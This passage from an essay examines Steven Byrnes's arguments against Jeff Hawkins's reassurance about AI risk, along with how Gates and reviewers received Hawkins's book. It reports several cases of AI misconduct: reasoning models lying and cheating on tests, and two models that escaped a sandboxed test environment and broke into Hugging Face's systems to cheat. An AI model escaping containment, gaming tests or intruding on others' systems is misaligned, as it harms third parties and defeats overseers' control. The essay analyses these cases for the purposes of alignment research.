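Byrnes returns to Hawkins in a brief section of the series. He credits Hawkins with thinking about where his own research leads, when many scientists treat AGI as someone else's problem. He then concentrates on two objections.

One restates the review's answer to the map argument. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins explains why a cortex alone is harmless and then mentions, as if it were unrelated, that future machines will also have something in place of the old brain. Byrnes objects, "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" He admits his paraphrase may be a bit mean. It leaves out Hawkins's remarks about safeguards and about machines that accept new requests, which the review had answered separately.

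The other objection, which is new, concerns where motives come from. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins places the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to unravel the secrets of the universe, in the cortex, and hunger and lust in the old brain. Byrnes thinks every motive ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. In one chapter of his book, Hawkins writes that the cortex's model of the world has no goals or values, but in a later one he identifies "we" with that model and describes us as imagining a better future while the old brain threatens to ruin it. Byrnes finds this contradictory, because a model without values could not prefer one future to another.

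In the review, Hawkins's wish to thwart his old brain had illustrated how learned values can drift from innate ones. The new objection bears more directly on safety, because if curiosity and benevolence came with the cortex, engineers who copied a cortex would get both without having to design them.

### Why learning alone does not produce kindness

Byrnes's simplest argument uses MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. He says that if its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. The example shows that this kind of learner needs some reward before it wants anything, but not that the reward has to be social, since a machine that wanted only money might discover that cooperating earns it more. Byrnes answers that such a machine would cooperate only while doing so was profitable. If honesty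 were in its interest in 95 per cent of situations, it would still have no reason to be honest in the other 5 per cent.

He also cites neuroscience research that has found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. The essay in Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company. Byrnes expects human friendship and justice to have similar origins. The experiments are good evidence of innate circuits for sociability in mice, but they do not show how an innate drive would develop into a human sense of justice, which involves much more learning.

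Byrnes thinks general intelligence doesn't require kindness, because high-functioning sociopaths can plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. He therefore sorts the things an AGI's reward function might contain by whether intelligence requires them.

| Type of drive | Examples | What Byrnes expects developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps attention to human speech and activity | Include them, because the machine won't work otherwise |
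| Present in people but not needed for intelligence | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Leave them out unless someone works out how they operate |
| Absent from people and animals | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Include them, because they are easy to write and work well at first |

Byrnes concludes that the easiest approach would produce machines with no concern for people. This is partly a prediction about developers, who may be more careful than he expects. But he also thinks that developers who sincerely tried to write a drive for helpfulness would not know how.

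### Two routes to safe motives

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of the series, Byrnes describes two approaches to building AGI. To build a "controlled AGI", designers choose a goal, such as doing whatever the supervisor asks, and try to install it more or less directly. To build a "social-instinct AGI", they copy the innate drives behind human altruism, try to weaken those behind spite and the lust for power, and rely on the adjusted drives to produce good motives. He recommends research on both, since designers could combine them.

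Kind people show that human social instincts can produce kindness, while nothing in nature shows that a controlled AGI is possible. But a social-instinct AGI would differ from any person. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, its instincts would be an imperfect copy of human ones, and it might have ten times as many neurons. Its designers therefore couldn't point to decent people as proof that it was safe. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and Byrnes says no one has written the textbook on that yet.

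A good upbringing would not be enough without the instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families from birth, sometimes with gruesome results. Byrnes thinks an AGI's "childhood" would matter, especially if it took irreversible actions early. But a machine that keeps learning will eventually leave the environment its programmers chose, and may settle into behaviour that better suits its innate drives.

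Much of Byrnes's recent work concerns the social instincts. In late 2024 he published a sketch of how they might work in the brain, centred on what he calls the "compassion/spite circuit". In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, he says he has since divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward with different effects on everyday life. One of his 2025 posts uses "Sympathy Reward" to explain behaviour ranging from compassion to dehumanisation, and another uses "Approval Reward" to explain why people enforce norms and seek status. A colleague, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in an early draft of these posts, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them.

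Byrnes guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and norm-following amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code. If he is right, researchers could plausibly recover them. He also wants reinforcement-learning researchers, who have mostly studied how to maximise reward functions, to spend more time on what those functions should contain. A function that scores only visible behaviour cannot distinguish a machine that avoids doing wrong from one that avoids getting caught. He thinks the brain avoids this problem because its rewards also depend on what a person is thinking.

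By December 2025 Byrnes thought that both routes had severe problems and that possibly neither would work. He worried that a controlled AGI's goals might not survive as it learned new concepts and discovered new options, and that human social instincts might have good effects only in agents that think at human speed, live in a human society and face a balance of power. A superintelligent machine might meet none of those conditions, which weakens the best argument for the social-instinct route.

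### Who has taken up the work

Byrnes no longer works alone. Astera has funded him since August 2022, and he thanks several collaborators in his review of 2025. He turned the series into a 200-page preprint for readers who wanted to cite it but could not or would not cite blog posts. The Future of Life Institute covered the subject in a podcast episode, *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025). But he still thinks safety research covers this kind of AGI far less well than it covers language models.

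The essay in Asterisk is the most substantial endorsement of Byrnes's work. Its author calls the work a "remarkable synthesis" and proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. The author was already sympathetic, having suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. But the author cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not help anyone steer a superintelligence.

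Other readers have criticised Byrnes for being too optimistic. He thinks an AGI could care about how it acts as well as the future that results, which would make it less ruthless. A commenter objected that an AI averse to committing murder might still build a successor without that aversion, whereas an AI that wanted more people to live would build a successor that wanted the same. Byrnes replied that responsibility can extend to what one builds, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. He was not sure that this idea of responsibility would hold up.

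### The objection from language models

Many people now doubt that the problem is real because language models seem to have avoided it. For example, a coding model asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will not usually return an empty file, though an empty file has no leaks. *How hard a problem is alignment* attributes its author's falling concern mainly to the properties of these models and to progress in aligning them.

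In *Foom & Doom 2*, published in June 2025, Byrnes accepts that language models are mostly well behaved and attributes this to imitation. During pretraining, their first stage of training, they learn to predict human text, and they then produce the text they predict. A model will therefore write something helpful where people would.

People do not imitate each other in this automatic way. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if he wants some or wants to fit in. A brain-like AGI would likewise learn about human kindness as a fact about people, and would not want to copy it unless its reward function gave it that desire.

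Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of language models' competence to imitation, and illustrates the point with partly invented odds that a model will prove a difficult theorem:

- Before training, the chance is 10<sup>−50</sup>.
- After pretraining, it is 0.1 per cent.
- After training on human or AI feedback, it is 1 per cent.
- After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it is 30 per cent.

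In this example, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 per cent. This measure understates the practical importance of the later stages, which turn a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts into one that succeeds almost a third of the time. Byrnes expects the risk to grow as these stages do, because they reward success however the model achieves it. He cited reports that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

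The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments. He expects many current safety techniques, including training on human feedback and the study of models' internal workings, to carry over to systems like MuZero. He also expects developers to reach such systems gradually, perhaps with language models as components. Byrnes argues that feedback only slightly adjusts a language model that already behaves decently, whereas the reward would have to build all of a brain-like AGI's behaviour from scratch. He argues that a powerful agent trained that hard would find and exploit the errors in any scoring system that had learned from examples.

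The answer depends partly on what form AGI takes. *My research agenda and work* describes language models with added systems for continuous learning and executive function as the most likely route to AI that could take over, but allows that Byrnes's kind of AI might overtake them. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI will very likely still use neural networks, so a "new paradigm" may not be entirely new. If AGI is a hybrid, researchers could not assume that the good behaviour of language models would survive, but they would not have to start from scratch.

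### The limits of language models

Byrnes doubts that language models will become AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, published in December 2025, he guessed that the way they are trained would produce ever more impressive tools, but that progress would level off before it produced machines that could run the world by themselves. He conceded that it had not levelled off yet. If language models do become AGI, he does not expect their good behaviour to last, because he thinks they would probably get there by relying much more on reinforcement learning and much less on human text.

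In January 2026 Byrnes wrote that the language models of the time could not really figure things out beyond what humans already know, as human societies can, and that they fell far short of founding a company and growing it over years, without human help, to a billion dollars in annual revenue. Newer models have come out since. In June 2026 he stood by his earlier scepticism but regretted having used the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines, which keep improving at chess without becoming able to take over the world. One reader replied that the newest models were already superhuman in important ways, though their abilities were uneven.

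Language models do not always behave well. Byrnes notes that a coding model asked to remove memory leaks might sometimes delete all the code. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted that some early reinforcement learning used faulty tasks in which a model could succeed by lying and cheating. Developers can fix such tasks, but Byrnes does not know whether they can train models to be more competent without making them more inclined to scheme. The behaviour of language models is also weak evidence about brain-like AGI, which nobody has built and which would not begin by imitating people.

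### When it might arrive

In the revised series, Byrnes forecasts that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, which from January 2026 means between 2031 and 2051. He adds that it could take more or less time, and jokes that he would bet on "between zero and infinity years". He uses the forecast mainly to argue that people should start preparing now.

Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might need only a couple of attempts to build a Steering Subsystem good enough for intelligence, though not for safety. Once a complete algorithm exists, he expects engineering and training to add only a couple of years. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the learning algorithm. In June 2026 he said that language models would help researchers find it only in the way existing software tools do. If they help more than that, brain-like AGI could arrive sooner, leaving less time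 to work out its reward function.

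## What Bill Gates and other readers endorsed or disputed

Most of the published praise for *A Thousand Brains* is for Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, and some is for the prospect of brain-based AI. Admirers who defend the chapter on existential risk are much harder to find. A reader can accept the theory without expecting anyone to build AI from it, or expect brain-based AI without thinking it safe.

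### Gates's recommendation

Bill Gates, who got to know Hawkins in the 1990s through his work on mobile computing, included *A Thousand Brains* in his list of five books for the holidays in November 2021. GeekWire quoted him calling it much more theoretical than the books about the brain he had read by academic neuroscientists. He thought it suitable for people with little background in brain science or computing. He praised its "fascinating insights into the architecture of the brain" and found "tantalizing clues" in it about intelligent machines.

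In January 2022, Gates posted a short review on Goodreads. He recommended Hawkins's book to anyone who wants to know what it might take to create a true AI, and said it offered "a fascinating theory". He didn't say the theory was correct, and his remarks don't address whether such an AI would be dangerous.

In the section on risks in "The Age of AI has begun", an essay of 21 March 2023 that Fortune (2023) covered the same day, Gates named three books that had shaped his thinking: Hawkins's, *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom and *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. He wrote that he did not agree with everything in them and that their authors did not agree with one another. Bostrom, for example, treats the loss of control over AI as a grave danger, while Hawkins dismisses it. *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, a forum post for readers who follow alignment, quotes Gates's passage on the books, but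 its own summary credits only Bostrom and Tegmark.

Gates thought developers might take a decade or a century to generalise a learning algorithm and run it at computer speed, and he expected an extremely powerful AGI once they did. Hawkins thought AGI feasible for a similar reason, and Gates's time range is almost as wide as Byrnes's. But Gates also thought such systems would probably be able to set their own goals, and he asked what would happen if those goals conflicted with humanity's interests.

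Hawkins's comparison of the cortex to a map is a better reply to this worry than to Byrnes, who never assumed that machines would develop goals on their own.

### Gates's earlier views on the risk

Gates had worried about superintelligence long before he read the book. In January 2015 a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat it would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes him as replying that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to cause concern a few decades later. He agreed with Elon Musk on this, and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

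By 2023 Gates was less worried. In his March essay he acknowledged that a machine might decide humans were a threat or stop caring about them. But he thought the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier, because none of the recent breakthroughs had brought strong AI substantially closer. That July, Fortune reported that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity and take over the world.

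This is the closest Gates came to Hawkins's conclusion, and the book may have helped reassure him. But the reason he gave in March was that strong AI was not yet near, whereas Hawkins argues that strong AI would be safe even after it arrived.

### The Gates Foundation's grant

Quach (2024) reported in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, on the news site Semafor, that the foundation had awarded Numenta $2.7 million to support Hawkins's research. Numenta planned to use the money to write software based on his theory and release the code through the Thousand Brains Project.

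Hawkins said the foundation had approached Numenta because it was interested in the theory and felt that current AI systems had limitations. He said it also thought that "sensorimotor" systems, which learn by moving and sensing as a fingertip does on a coffee cup, would be very helpful for global health. If this account from the grant's recipient is accurate, the foundation funded Numenta because it saw promise in brain-based AI, and Hawkins's view of the risk played no part.

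The grant was also small. By July 2023 Microsoft had put nearly 5,000 times as much, $13 billion, into OpenAI, and Gates had advised on the two companies' partnership. Hawkins hoped the money would attract researchers who wanted to move beyond language models, and said there was "pent up demand for something outside of transformers". Quach was unsure that Hawkins's ideas would work, and wrote that nobody could fully test the theory yet.

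Since the project became independent, Hawkins and the project's leader, Viviane Clay, have published their revised theory of the thalamus, which is progress on the neuroscience. The foundation reportedly hoped for machines that would be useful in health care, and a better account of how people read tilted letters is only an early step towards that.

### Gates in 2026

Gates's favourite book on AI later became *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. In his late 2024 review, quoted in BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’*, he listed the risks of economic disruption, misuse by bad actors and "the control problem", the difficulty of keeping AI systems aligned with human values and interests as they become more advanced. In his annual letter at the start of 2026, according to GeekWire, his top concern about AI was that a non-government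 group would use open-source tools to design a bioterrorism weapon.

On 26 August 2026, Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words arguing that preparing for AI should be the world's top priority. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, identifies its main warnings as vanishing jobs, criminals with much greater powers and harm to children's development. In an abridged version, *Guest essay*, Gates discusses loss of control in a couple of sentences, noting that AI systems already occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend.

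He was more direct in interviews. He told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was something to worry about "many years from now", but was no longer convinced. He cited a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had argued with Byrnes about language models. Greenblatt had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their creators.

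In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), Gates put AI control among the risks "flashing either yellow or red". He saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he did not expect one.

Gates and Hawkins now disagree about control, partly because they have different machines in mind. Gates is worried about the systems that AI companies are building today, which Hawkins does not consider truly intelligent. They are closer on misuse, such as fraud, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons, because Hawkins also thinks the risks lie in what people do with AI.

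Pringle adds a case that Gates did not mention. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had gone to extreme lengths for a rather narrow goal.

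In his book, Hawkins asked why anyone would design a machine that pursued one request regardless of everything else. By OpenAI's account, nobody designed these models to attack another company, and the behaviour came from their pursuit of the task. The case therefore supports Byrnes's reply that a designer need not intend such behaviour. Hawkins's other condition was that a dangerous machine would need enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. The case is much weaker evidence on that point, because breaking into one company's systems falls far short of defeating all human opposition.

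### Dawkins and the reviewers

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the foreword to Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* and called the book exhilarating. He thought the Thousand Brains Theory and the idea of reference frames were each profound enough to fill a book. He compared Hawkins's book with *On the Origin of Species*, but described it as having many exciting ideas "rather than one huge idea like Darwin's". He recalled that T. H. Huxley, on finishing Darwin's book, had called himself extremely stupid for not having thought of the idea, but he did not claim that brain scientists would necessarily react to Hawkins in the same way.

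Reviewers in the general press also mainly praised what the book says about the brain. The Financial Times called Hawkins's book "fascinating", a quote the publisher uses in its advertising, and later named it one of its best books of 2021. Kirkus Reviews found the theory "intriguing" but thought newcomers might struggle with the detail. The South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* praised his "crisp explanations".

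The neuroscientist Tali Sharot, who reviewed the book for the New York Times, admired its account of neuroanatomy and wrote that Hawkins "keeps the reader constantly engaged", but she noted that the theory was untested. Her reservation matters more than most of the praise, because clear writing and an attractive idea don't show that every cortical column models whole objects.

*Spaghetti, anyone?*, a review in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, did address the safety claim. It welcomes the theory and reports, without endorsing, Hawkins's confidence that superintelligent computers pose no threat in themselves.

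Ordinary readers liked the book too. About three-quarters of its nearly 7,000 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars, but those ratings are for the whole book, from grid cells to human extinction, and not for its AI arguments alone.

### Readers who disputed the risk argument

Criticism of Hawkins on this subject predates *A Thousand Brains*. In his 2005 review of *On Intelligence*, Peter McCluskey faulted Hawkins for taking too little care over safety, 14 years before Byrnes first wrote about Hawkins.

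Some admirers of the theory were not persuaded by the part about machines. *A Thousand Brains* begins with the brain, then turns to machine intelligence and the future of humanity. The blogger who wrote *How does the brain work?* (2022) considered the first 112 pages the best part, and thought that in both his books Hawkins "loses his way" when he speculates about artificial brains. He complained of logical inconsistencies and of generalisations tied too closely to human biology. His criticism is of Hawkins's picture of future AI as a whole, and does not by itself imply that he fears such AI.

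A commenter on Byrnes's review also separated the first part of the book from the rest, but with AI safety in mind, finding the first part profoundly interesting and potentially world-changing, and the rest shallow and wrong compared with the discussion of AI safety on LessWrong. Byrnes rejected Hawkins's reassurance about AI risk, but his review persuaded another commenter to look further into approaches to AGI based on neuroscience, since they might be important and might need different alignment methods.

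Few other alignment researchers have written about the book at length, so the community's written response comes largely from Byrnes. Many people in the community will know Hawkins's chapter mainly through a critic's account.

Hawkins discussed AI risk in person with the podcaster Sam Harris, who takes it seriously. Their conversation, Harris's *The Future of Intelligence* (2021), included the alignment problem, the distinction between reason and emotion, and "bad outcomes vs existential risk".

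The last of these matters a good deal because Byrnes's argument about motives is enough to show that bad outcomes are likely, but not that extinction is. If the machine that runs a company falsifies its share price, the shareholders and perhaps the economy suffer, but humanity survives.

### What Hawkins has said since

Hawkins is not known to have changed his mind. In his 2025 interview with Jim Rutt, his clearest recent statement on the subject, he kept to the book's position.

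In the 2024 interview with Quach, he also compared his work to the beginnings of computing under John von Neumann and Alan Turing. He said they could not anticipate mobile phones or satellite navigation, but knew they were building something "super powerful". The comparison fits his belief that the danger lies in how people apply a technology. But if inventors cannot foresee the applications, as he suggests, that danger is hard to guard against.

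According to the description of an interview in Lenovo's *Life with Machines Ep. #14*, Hawkins dismisses deep learning as fancy pattern matching and predicts that brain-like AI will eventually surpass human intelligence. In the book, he had argued that no machine could surpass people in every field. The two positions are compatible if he expects machines to be better at many things but not everything. However, a machine would not need to be better at everything to be hard to control, and the more capable Hawkins expects machines to be, the more the goals someone gives them matter.
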